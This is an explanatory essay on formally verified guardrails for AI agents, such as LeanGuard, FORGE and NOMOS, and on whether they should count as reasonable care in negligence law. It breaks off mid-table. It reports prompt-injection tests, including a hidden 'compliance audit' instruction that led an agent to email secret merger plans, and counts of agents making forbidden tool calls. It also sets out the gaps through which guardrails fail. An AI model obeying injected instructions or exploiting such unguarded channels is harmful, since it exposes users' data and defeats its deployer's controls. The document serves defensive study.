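# Whether formal enforcement of agent policies should count as reasonable care in liability law

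## What are formal enforcement and reasonable care, and why would one bear on the other?

Formal enforcement of agent policies is a way to control AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps using tools such as booking systems, email or payments. The company that runs the agent writes its rules in a mathematically exact language, and separate software checks every action against those rules before it happens. In the strictest versions, a mathematical proof shows that the software allows only actions that satisfy the rules. Reasonable care is the legal term for the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances. In many lawsuits, a company must pay for harm only if it failed to meet that standard. Formal enforcement becomes relevant to reasonable care when an agent harms someone despite the checking software and the company offers the proof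 as evidence that it was careful.

An airline might put an agent on its website to answer customers and handle cancellations and refunds. A passenger writes that she can no longer fly on Friday. The agent, a language model connected to the airline's systems, looks up her booking, asks whether she wants to cancel, and sends the booking system a tool call, which is a structured request, to cancel the reservation and return a stated sum to her card. The airline's rules on what the agent may do make up its policy. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) worked with airline rules of this kind, which forbid the agent to cancel a flight that has already departed, to cancel a non-refundable ticket, or to cancel before it has looked up the flight's details. Two companies are usually responsible for different parts of this arrangement. The developer (EU law says "provider") builds the model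 or the agent, and the deployer, here the airline, puts it to use.

Suppose the agent confuses two passengers with the same surname. It cancels the ticket of a man who never contacted the airline and refunds his fare to the woman in the chat. He finds out at the airport and buys a new ticket at that day's price. The airline's written policy forbade both the cancellation and the refund, but a written policy prevents such mistakes only if something makes the agent follow it.

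### Three ways to make an agent follow a policy

The easiest method is to put the policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call such defences a "best-effort heuristic", because nothing guarantees that the model will comply. In one of their tests, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained an instruction, disguised as a compliance audit, to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent's prompt included a warning against leaking data, but the agent sent the plans in all five trials. When the researchers put a checker between the agent and its email tool, nothing leaked in any trial.

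Five trials on a small and now dated model can't establish how often the agents that companies run today fail. The same researchers also tested three much stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with written company policies. With the policy in their prompts throughout, the models completed an average of 74.7% of the airline tasks without the checker and 81.5% with it. In retail, the increase was smaller, from 86.3% to 87.4%. So even capable models complete fewer tasks when they rely on instructions alone, though the difference depends on the business and may be smaller for newer models.

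A company can also set a second language model to watch the first. *NOMOS* (2026) describes two such systems. In GuardAgent, a guard model writes and runs checking code for each request. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents, then relies on a model to reason about them while the agent works. A model used as a judge can read the whole policy, including rules that are hard to word exactly, such as "offer compensation only for a justified complaint", but it makes mistakes. Sankar and colleagues used one to grade finished conversations and then audited 88 that it had flagged. In 18 cases, the judge wrongly flagged an agent for switching on a customer's roaming, although the system's records showed that the phone line was abroad. Other flags pointed to requirements that the researchers had left out of their exact rules. The judge therefore caught things that a rule-checker could not,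 but someone had to go through the flags by hand to tell which those were.

The remaining method puts a rule-checker outside the model and keeps language models out of the decision. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, so each tool call goes first to the checker, which allows or blocks it. In the airline's case, the checker would compare the name on the booking with the identity of the customer in the chat, find that they differ, and block the cancellation. A persuasive customer or a hidden instruction can still mislead the model, but the booking record doesn't change.

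Any competent programmer could write a simple checker like that. The words "formal" and "proved" each add a further requirement, and "formal" applies to the rules. The English sentence "refunds need the customer's confirmation" doesn't specify which customer must confirm, what they must confirm, or how recently. A formal specification states all or part of the policy in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Each of those terms then has a definition, and any tool call, given the facts, either satisfies the rules or breaks them.

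"Proved" concerns the software that applies the rules. Testing reveals only the mistakes that show up in the cases somebody tried, while a proof covers every case. Sankar and colleagues wrote their checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that whenever the checker allows a tool call, the call satisfies the specification. The proof holds for every policy written in their rule language and every sequence of earlier events. A verified guardrail is software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call and comes with a proof of this kind. Palumbo and colleagues' checker also applies formal rules and has a guarantee that follows from its design, but Sankar and colleagues go further by providing a machine-checked proof of the decision procedure.

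In Sankar and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, agents without the guardrail carried out at least 33 tool calls that the specification forbade, and agents with it carried out none. The theorem had already ruled out violations by agents with the guardrail, since the researchers measured violations against the same specification that the guardrail enforces. The 33 violations are more informative because they show that small models (the largest had 27 billion parameters) do break such rules when nothing stops them.

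The guarantee is always conditional. For Sankar and colleagues, it depends on the specification and on the trusted inputs, which are the facts the guardrail takes as true, such as booking records and customer confirmations. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if the policy permits an unsafe action, the checker will permit it too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of such checkers, similarly warns that "certified" does not mean "universal semantic safety".

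### Negligence and strict liability

The passenger who lost his seat wants his money back. Under English law, he has to claim against a company rather than the agent, because an AI system is not a legal person, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. His lawyer would first look at any contract he has with the airline. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026 that guides courts without binding them, covers both contract and negligence. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most liability for AI, and negligence to provide the main framework where no contract settles the matter.

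A person or company is liable in negligence for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom it owed a duty of care. Canada's Supreme Court set out four elements in *Mustapha v. Culligan*, as quoted in the UBC Wiki. The claimant must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that the defendant breached the standard of care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage in fact and in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives essentially the same elements for the United States, and English law differs little. In all three countries the claimant ordinarily has to prove each element, usually on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not.

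The passenger's negligence claim may fail on duty and damage before a court considers the guardrail. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, but that duties to protect people from other kinds of loss are narrower. The passenger has lost only money, and American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the agent had instead deleted a request for medical oxygen from his booking and he had fallen ill on board, his claim would be for bodily injury, which falls under the general duty.

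Liability also depends on who the defendant is. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. That leaves the companies closer to the customer, here the airline and the firm that built its application, more exposed to liability.

A defendant is in breach if their conduct fell below reasonable care, which courts judge by such things as precedent, expert evidence and industry practice. Breach alone does not make a defendant liable. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a man had driven an overloaded motorcycle too fast in wet weather with his wife on the back. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, the tyre deflated, and she suffered a severe brain injury in the crash. Nobody disputed that he had been negligent, but the court held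 that a claimant must generally also show that she would not have suffered the loss "but for" the negligence. She does not have to show this with scientific precision, and the court ordered a new trial on that basis.

Suppose the airline had no guardrail, and a court considered that careless. Under this test, the passenger would still have to show that a guardrail would have prevented the cancellation. If the agent mixed up two customers whose records were correct, he probably could, since a check on the name would have blocked the call. But if an employee had earlier attached his booking to the woman's account by mistake, a guardrail that relied on the record would have allowed the same cancellation, so its absence made no difference.

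Strict liability removes breach from the list because it does not depend on whether the defendant took care. The standard example is products liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, a claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. Evidence that the seller took care does not defeat such a claim, although evidence about the guardrail might still help to show that the product had no defect. Van der Merwe and colleagues, however, describe American products liability as a mixture of rules, some of them close to negligence, and report that courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. The Taskforce reads the English statute in a similar way, so a claim over a website agent would generally fall outside it.

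### From good engineering to proof of care

A guardrail bears on the breach element of a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a developer that takes substantial precautions lowers the risk that a court will find a lack of reasonable care if its system injures someone. A&O Shearman's lawyers similarly say that the extensive safeguards of established general-purpose model developers may show that they met the standard.

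Some legal writing ties care more closely to the way a system is built. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats safeguards as evidence that can also count against a company, because safeguards that users can easily bypass reflect an unreasonable design choice if sturdier ones were feasible. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which an agent meets the standard of reasonable care if its interface and architecture enforce certain norms of cooperation with the user. The required parts include "constraint verification gates". This proposal would change the law by making a type of engineering the legal test. On the engineering side, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) predicts that insurers could offer a discount for a signed proof, and that a vendor offering human review will lose business to a vendor whose proof the customer's software can recheck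 in under a second.

Tests and proofs can largely show whether a verified guardrail is good engineering. But whether a court, regulator or insurer should treat it as proof of care depends on everything the company did, including its decision to let an agent issue refunds at all, its choice of rules and its response to early complaints. An airline could have a guardrail that flawlessly enforces careless rules, or it could take good care without a guardrail by having an employee approve every refund. The law draws a related distinction for safety regulations. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that, unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with them as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A public authority sets those regulations, whereas a guardrail's proof concerns rules that the deployer chose for itself.

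The exact question, then, supposes that an agent has caused harm although a verified guardrail was in place and worked as proved. How far should that fact count towards a finding that the company took reasonable care? A regulator meets the question in another form, usually before any harm, when it decides whether a system satisfies a legal requirement. An insurer meets it when it sets the price and terms of an insurance policy. For a court there are four possible answers:

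- No special weight: the company gets no credit for the proof as such, and the court assesses its care as it would if the guardrail were ordinary software.
- Evidence: the company may rely on the proof as one sign of care, and the court decides how much it is worth beside the other facts.
- Rebuttable presumption: the court must conclude that the company took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise.
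- Full defence: a company that has met stated conditions, such as running a verified guardrail, is not liable even if the claimant could show carelessness elsewhere, an arrangement that lawyers call a safe harbour.

In a negligence case, the claimant already has to prove breach. The presumption would therefore change the result only if it also changed what he must show, for instance by requiring him to identify a particular fault in the specification or the trusted inputs.

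## What does a verified guardrail prove?

The proof behind a verified guardrail covers its own decisions and takes the specification and the trusted inputs as given. These limits are explicit in LeanGuard, a system that Sankar and colleagues released in November 2026, because its designers wrote out both the theorem and its conditions.

### One refund request, step by step

The passenger who can no longer fly on Friday asks for a refund. The agent makes an ordinary tool call to cancel the booking and return $240 to the original card. LeanGuard intercepts the call before it reaches the booking system and treats everything in it as untrusted. The agent never writes rules, proofs or approval records, so it can't get a call through by claiming that the customer has agreed.

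A component called the domain adapter then takes a snapshot of the airline's records. It checks that the call is well formed and works out the facts the rules depend on, such as who owns the booking and whether the flight has left. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence. If someone has typed "customer has approved the refund" into a comment field, the agent may treat it as true, but the comment has no effect on the decision.

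The software around the agent builds a proposal containing the action, the amount, the booking and the details shown to the customer, and ties it to the state of the records at that moment. The customer's "yes" counts once and only for that proposal, so the agent can't reuse it to cancel a second booking or refund a different sum.

LeanGuard now applies the rules. If they allow the call, it logs the attempt before contacting the booking system, and afterwards it logs success, failure or an unknown outcome. Logging the attempt first helps prevent duplicate refunds. Suppose the booking system processes the refund but times out before replying, and the agent tries again. The log already contains the first attempt, so a rule that permits one refund per booking blocks the second. If the rules deny the call, the agent can receive the name of the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer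 for confirmation.

### The admission rule

LeanGuard's policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions. A permit places an action among those the agent may take at all, and without one the answer is no. A requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules an action out whatever else is true. Sankar and colleagues combine them in a single formula, which reads in words:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no evaluation error occurs)

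The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". Rules can also require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that it has remained true since some earlier event. "The agent has looked up this booking" is an "at least once" rule.

The table applies a simplified version of the airline rules to two invented requests. In the first, the agent picks the customer's own booking. In the second, it picks the booking of the man with the same surname, and the customer presses "yes" without reading the booking number.

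| Condition | Her own booking | The man's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: cancelling is one of the agent's tools | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the agent has identified the customer | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the agent has looked up this booking | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the booking belongs to this customer | holds | **fails** |
| Requirement: the flight has not departed | holds | holds |
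| Requirement: the fare is refundable | holds | holds |
| Requirement: the customer confirmed this exact refund | holds | holds |
| Prohibitions that apply | none | none |
| Evaluation errors | none | none |
| Decision | allow | deny |

One failed requirement blocks the call, even if all the others hold. An error also blocks it, which matters when data is missing. Suppose the booking record has no entry for the fare type, and the programmer has written the refund rule as "the fare is not non-refundable". A program that ignored the missing entry would approve the refund, because nothing in the record marks the fare as non-refundable. LeanGuard treats the missing entry as an error and denies the call.

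### The theorem and its conditions

Sankar and colleagues prove that if LeanGuard returns "allow", the situation satisfies the mathematical meaning of the formula above, and LeanGuard sends a call to its tool only after allowing it.

The researchers defined the meaning of the rules separately from the program, in a Lean library for temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. If the meaning were just whatever the program computes, the theorem would be trivially true. They then proved that the program and the separate definition agree on every possible history. A programming mistake in the handling of "at least once", for example, would have made the proof fail. Lean checks the proof when the company builds the policy, not while a customer waits. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

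A company in court would want to claim something stronger, namely that its agent could not have made a change that the specification forbids. That claim follows from the theorem only under further conditions:

- The adapter reports the company's records faithfully.
- Every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard.
- Confirmation records are accurate. The theorem establishes that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but the step that turns a conversation into such a record lies outside it.

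The proofs apply to the formal specification, not the written policy. For their tests on τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues formalised only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand. The proofs would not reveal a rule that they misread or left out. However, the specification has only 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines, so an expert witness could read it in full.

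The condition about confirmations failed in the researchers' own tests, where a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced a wrong record. One approval, for instance, left out the customer's limit on what she would pay. LeanGuard then allowed the call, as the theorem implies.

### What the tests add

The experiments measure how often agents break the rules without a guardrail and how much ordinary work they fail to finish with one, neither of which the theorem establishes.

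On τ²-bench, five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks without a guardrail, for a total of 1,390 episodes. The 33 forbidden calls mentioned earlier occurred in 28 of those episodes, or 2%. In 17 of the calls, the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as identifying the customer. In 14, the action was not allowed given what the records showed, and three calls broke an outright ban (one call is counted in two categories). The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

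LeanGuard blocked 1,702 calls before they ran, across two versions of the experiment. That count is a poor estimate of the harm prevented. Agents often repeated a blocked call, and 534 of the blocked calls were to tools the agent wasn't meant to use, mostly from telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone. When the researchers replayed the unguarded episodes, several hundred calls failed some rule, but only the 33 had changed a record.

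Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its denials, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.21). Without explanations, success fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The effect varied by type of business. With explanations, success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while airline and telecom each gained about two and a half percentage points. A retailer could not safely assume from the overall figure that the guardrail would not reduce its own task success.

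LeanGuard had larger effects, both good and bad, on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Direct attacks, which put the malicious instruction in the prompt, succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. For indirect attacks, which put the instruction in material the agent reads, the success rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not to change them, so every legitimate booking, trade or email failed along with the malicious ones. In travel, finance and legal work, agents completed no legitimate tasks.

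Telecom is the more informative part of that experiment because its legitimate tasks rarely involve changing a record. The agent completed about the same share of those tasks without the guardrail (75.1%) as with it (75.3%), while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Across DTap, none of the attacks that still succeeded used a call that changed a record. Most worked through what the agent told the user.

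LeanGuard can also prove that a corrected call would be acceptable. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call and had Lean search for a nearby version that the rules allow. In 88 cases, Lean found such a version and proved it acceptable, typically within two milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the episodes had ended, so its effect on a live agent is unknown.

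### What other designs prove, and when

Four other designs from 2026 put formal rules between an agent and its tools. One is FORGE, the system by Palumbo and colleagues whose tests appeared earlier. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. *NOMOS* presents a compiler of the same name that turns a policy document into rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol for financial firms. The protocol uses Lean differently from LeanGuard.

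| Design | What it establishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Machine-checked proof that the decision procedure follows the rules for every call | Once, when the company builds the policy |
| FORGE | Argument from the system's design that an action the rules deny never runs | At design; the rules run on each call |
| Cedar pipeline | Automatic checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect | Before deployment |
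| NOMOS | Automatic checks that each rule can work with the available tools; no proof | Before deployment, and partly again on loading |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | Proof that one particular action satisfies the rules | At every action |

FORGE stands out because its rules can use facts about what influenced an agent's action. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. The rules are written in Datalog, a query language that can follow these links through any number of steps. One rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted material and a secret file. The agent can still use the same tool to email a summary of a public document. An unnecessary link in the graph leads to too much blocking, while a missing link means the rules don't account for part of what happened. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee therefore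 depends on complete interception and accurate facts, much as LeanGuard's does.

FORGE's median decision time is under a millisecond, but its stricter rules prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read, adding rules about where each instruction came from cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced completion of legitimate tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%.

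The remaining designs rely on autoformalization, in which a language model translates the written policy into a formal specification. Mistakes enter during this translation, and *NOMOS* contains the best measurements of them. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Other rules required the customer's approval to check a flight's status, or depended on information that the relevant tool never receives. Defects like these affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer.

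A proof like LeanGuard's would not catch the authentication mistake, because a guardrail that blocks everyone still follows its rule perfectly. NOMOS catches it by comparing the rule with the list of tools. It also replays the finished rules over recorded conversations to find rules that work but do the wrong thing. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the finished rule banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. In the replay, that rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from conversations that had ended well.

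NOMOS reduced the violation rate among calls that change records from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. (The airline starting rate is 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule.) NOMOS counted violations against a separately written version of the policy, while LeanGuard, which reported zero, counted them against the guardrail's own rules. LeanGuard's hand-corrected rules may well be closer to the written policy than NOMOS's automatic ones, but its result can't show this because it didn't test the rules against the policy.

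Mondl and colleagues use two critics to improve the translation. A program checks the Cedar rules for errors of form, and a language model judges whether they mean what the policy means. They call the output "formally verified policies", but the formal checks cover only syntax and consistency, and the model that judges meaning can be wrong. They tested the rules by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with medical records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and hand-coded 23 of the rules. The automatic pipeline covered more of the policy and blocked many runs that the hand-coded rules had not flagged.

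Blocking more is a doubtful measure of quality, though. On the ordinary, non-adversarial tasks, 259 runs tried to write to a patient's record, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of them. A rule banning all writes would have blocked all 259. Two of the Cedar rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any write. Those requirements may be sensible, and a live agent might have met them after a denial, but a replay can't show whether it would have.

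The Lean-Agent Protocol requires a proof each time an agent acts. For example, a compliance officer might write that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system called Aristotle translates the rule into Lean, which must then prove that each proposed trade complies before the trade goes through. Lean rejects translations that are inconsistent or incomplete, but if Aristotle wrote 100% instead of 10%, Lean would prove that a ruinous trade complied. The design therefore doesn't support Rashie's conclusion that firms could remain "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". Rashie does name the translation step as the main vulnerability and plans to compare the system's verdicts with human compliance reviews. The paper reports no tests of the protocol, and its five-microsecond speed figure comes from Amazon's testing of Cedar.

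### Which policies can a guardrail enforce at all?

Some policies can't be enforced this way, even if they are translated perfectly. *What Can Be Enforced?* examines which policies a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action and can't undo an action afterwards. The gate must never let a violation through or interfere with an agent that is complying.

The paper proves that a gate can meet both demands when two conditions hold, and only then. First, the policy must be what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. "Never refund a customer more than $500 in a day" is a safety property because the violation happens with the refund that crosses the limit. Second, the gate must be able to determine, from the history it stores and the facts it receives, whether everything so far has been acceptable.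 For the refund limit, it needs a running total for each customer and a reliable clock.

The paper's counterexample is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the policy has been violated and the money is already gone. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an agent that was about to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but a gate that must decide immediately has no correct option. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't help.

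A company can often rewrite such a policy so that the confirmation comes first. LeanGuard's rules about time all depend only on past events, which keeps them enforceable. Duties to act are harder to enforce. If an airline's policy promises a refund to every passenger whose flight it cancels, and the agent never issues one, there is no tool call to block. The proof would remain valid even though no passenger received the promised refund.

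The result also assumes that the gate receives correct answers to its factual questions. That is realistic when the question is who owns a booking, but much less so when it is whether an email contains personal information, which usually takes a fallible judge such as a language model to decide. Even the best possible gate then faces a trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate actions, and no way of combining the same information can improve on that trade-off. In the paper's experiment, 23 judges scored 132 short instructions. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the researchers' calibration method required blocking everything, whichever judge was used. At a 10% target, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The sample included only 35 violations and left out the context a real tool call would have, so the percentages are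 weak evidence about current products. The trade-off is a mathematical result and would remain with better judges, though it could become much milder.

A rule that can never take effect protects nobody, so a company would want software that can detect such rules. The paper proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. If counters can only increase and each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, a program can always do it, though it may need a lot of computation. This more restricted language can still express spending caps, quotas and bans on acting after a customer withdraws permission. A deployer that wants to check its own rules therefore has a reason to choose the restricted language.

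### Checking what the agent says

These guardrails all inspect tool calls, but most of what a customer-service agent produces is text. Amazon sells a product that applies formal rules to text. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, describes how a customer uploads a document, such as a refund policy, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it. When a chatbot drafts an answer, language models translate the question and answer into values for those variables, and a logic engine checks the values against the rules.

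AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), lists the main results a check can return. An answer is valid if it follows from the rules, invalid if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on unstated facts. For example, if the rules allow refunds only within 30 days of purchase, "You bought the ticket 40 days ago, so you can still get a refund" would be invalid, and "you can get a refund" with no purchase date given would be satisfiable.

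The last step uses exact logic, but it relies on a model to translate each answer anew. In LeanGuard, a model could draft the rules once and people could then correct them by hand, because tool calls already arrive as structured data, but nobody reviews each translated chat message. A valid result also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, if no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, the check might accept a student's claim that a fake note allows them to hand in homework late.

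Amazon advertises accuracy of "up to 99%", but the launch post doesn't describe the test behind that figure. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) specifies that the figure refers to detecting correct responses, so it doesn't show how often the service passes a wrong one. "Up to" also makes it a best case, not an average. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still used the figure in June 2026. The same month, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the company added a tool for customers who often get ambiguous translations, so translation evidently still needed work.

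The service also reports its findings without ever blocking an answer, so the company's own software has to withhold or rewrite a message that fails. The service is therefore not a verified guardrail in the sense defined earlier, even though it uses formal logic. A company that relied on it in court would have to show both what the logic engine found and what its own software did with each warning.

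## What does a verified guardrail leave uncovered, and when does it mislead?

A verified guardrail can work exactly as proved while the agent still harms a passenger. In each of the four test cases below, every guardrail decision matches the formal specification and the proof remains valid, but another condition necessary for the proof to protect the passenger is not met.

| Case | What happens | Condition that failed |
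|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | A gold member in business class may check four bags free. The specification says three, so the agent charges her $50 for the fourth. | The specification matches the airline's policy |
| Wrong record | An employee has attached a man's booking to a stranger's account. The agent cancels it when she asks to cancel her trip. | The trusted inputs are true |
| Unwatched channel | The airline gives the agent an email tool without connecting it to the guardrail. The agent emails the refunds team, which cancels the wrong booking. | Every consequential action passes through the guardrail |
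| Wrong words | The agent tells a passenger that she will get her money back if she simply misses the flight. She stays at home and loses the fare. | Harm comes only through tool calls |

Anyone who treats the proof as covering all of the agent's conduct relies on the last condition, which isn't stated in the soundness theorem.

### A wrong or missing rule

The baggage mistake occurred in a test reported in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model checks an agent's tool calls against a checklist. GPT-5.4 wrote the checklist from the 167-line airline policy in τ²-bench, and a reviewing model then looked for errors. When the researchers compared the resulting checklist with the policy by hand, they found 34 of 43 requirements stated exactly, eight stated partly and one missing. The missing one forbids a change of cabin after the passenger has flown part of the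 trip. The checklist also repeatedly gave the free allowance for gold members in business class as three bags instead of four.

That checklist was ordinary text, and the checking model could also read the original policy, so it had a chance to catch the error. A verified guardrail checks calls only against its specification. If the specification contained the same error, the guardrail would allow the $50 charge every time and block the agent if it followed the policy and tried to check the fourth bag free. Its log would show nothing unusual. An employee who compared the specification with the airline's baggage table could notice the error, and so could a passenger who knew her allowance.

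LeanGuard's specification also leaves out, by design, any rule that a check on tool calls can't enforce. *PolicyGuard* classifies 19 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as depending at least partly on the conversation. They include a duty to ask whether the passenger wants insurance and a ban on offering compensation that nobody has requested. A guardrail can cover some of these with confirmation records, but a booking request alone doesn't show whether the agent asked about insurance.

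The model that graded LeanGuard's conversations flagged 182 calls that the guardrail had allowed. Of these, 69 concerned conduct for which the specification had no rule, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. The grading model makes mistakes and flagged some conduct that the written policy doesn't regulate, so 69 is not a count of real violations. A reviewer might still check those calls for gaps in the specification.

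Autoformalization adds errors. One test in *NOMOS* switched off every check on the rules that a model had extracted, and eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. Comparing the rules with the list of tools, as described earlier, can find such defects, but a rule that works and applies slightly too broadly is harder to find. For example, the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. One tool handles both kinds of change, and the compiled rule blocked both.

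The researchers' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so it was found only in a review of individual refusals, not by comparing the two sets. Until then, the count of violations by unguarded agents included 10 cabin changes that broke no other rule. Human-written specifications can therefore be wrong too, and agreement between a human and a model may only mean that both misread the same sentence.

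A model can also translate a policy into rules accurately. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Those tests cover only situations their author thought of, and the policy is short. Still, the result is evidence against assuming model-written rules are usually bad.

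Longer and more intricate texts appear to be harder to translate into logic. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translated each rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. If the two logical versions were equivalent, the meaning had probably survived. Before any repairs, the versions were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The paper's repair method raised that share to between 79% and 95%.

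Exceptions were one persistent problem. The translation back into English sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and the next step then reversed its meaning. Refund policies contain many exceptions, such as "non-refundable unless the airline cancels the flight".

Agreement doesn't prove a translation is right, since a model that drops a condition at the start may never restore it. When a small language model compared the English versions, about 16% of the rules that passed the test still seemed to have changed in meaning. That model is unreliable on legal text, so the percentage is rough. Amrollahi and colleagues advise independent expert review before anyone uses such translations where safety depends on them.

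Writing the rules in Lean doesn't remove the need for that review. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined mathematical statements that seven systems had translated into Lean. A further check of meaning rejected 145 translations that Lean had accepted, and a review found real errors in 132 of them. Many of the errors were obvious, such as statements that are true whatever the facts. A refund rule with that defect would allow every refund, and the guardrail could prove that each one complied.

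A perfect translation can still carry over a mistake in the policy itself. In an earlier version of the same airline benchmark, the agent may offer $50 per passenger for a delay if the customer complains and wants to change or cancel the booking. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats this as a drafting error, because a passenger who keeps the booking has suffered the same delay. Nobody could find such an error by comparing the specification with the policy, but someone who knew why the airline offers compensation, or an employee who read the complaints, might notice it.

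### A wrong record

The misfiled booking passes the ownership check. The employee who attached it to the wrong account could have noticed the mistake. The airline could also compare the traveller's name with the account holder's, but people often book for relatives and colleagues, so requiring a strict match would block many proper cancellations. Messaging the traveller before cancelling would give him a chance to object.

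Confirmations are also trusted inputs. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, the judge flagged 182 allowed calls. In 71 of them, LeanGuard required a confirmation and had one on record, but the judge, reading only the conversation, disputed that the customer had consented. Some of those objections were probably wrong, but others may reflect the faulty confirmation records mentioned earlier. A log entry that a customer agreed is weaker evidence of consent than a record of the screen she saw and the button she pressed.

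Missing facts can be as harmful as false ones, depending on how a designer has written the rule. Suppose an airline wants to stop cancellations of bookings under dispute, and an employee forgets to enter a dispute. A rule that blocks cancellation when a dispute is on record would let the cancellation through, while a rule that requires a record saying "no dispute" would block it. *NOMOS* favours the second form for confirmations and authorisations for this reason. Palumbo and colleagues' rule language treats any fact that it can't derive as false, so a rule against leaking confidential files doesn't protect a file that nobody has labelled confidential.

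The software that supplies the facts can also contain bugs, and the history of verified software suggests that this is a likely place for them. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested it under network and file failures, and found 16 bugs:

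| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
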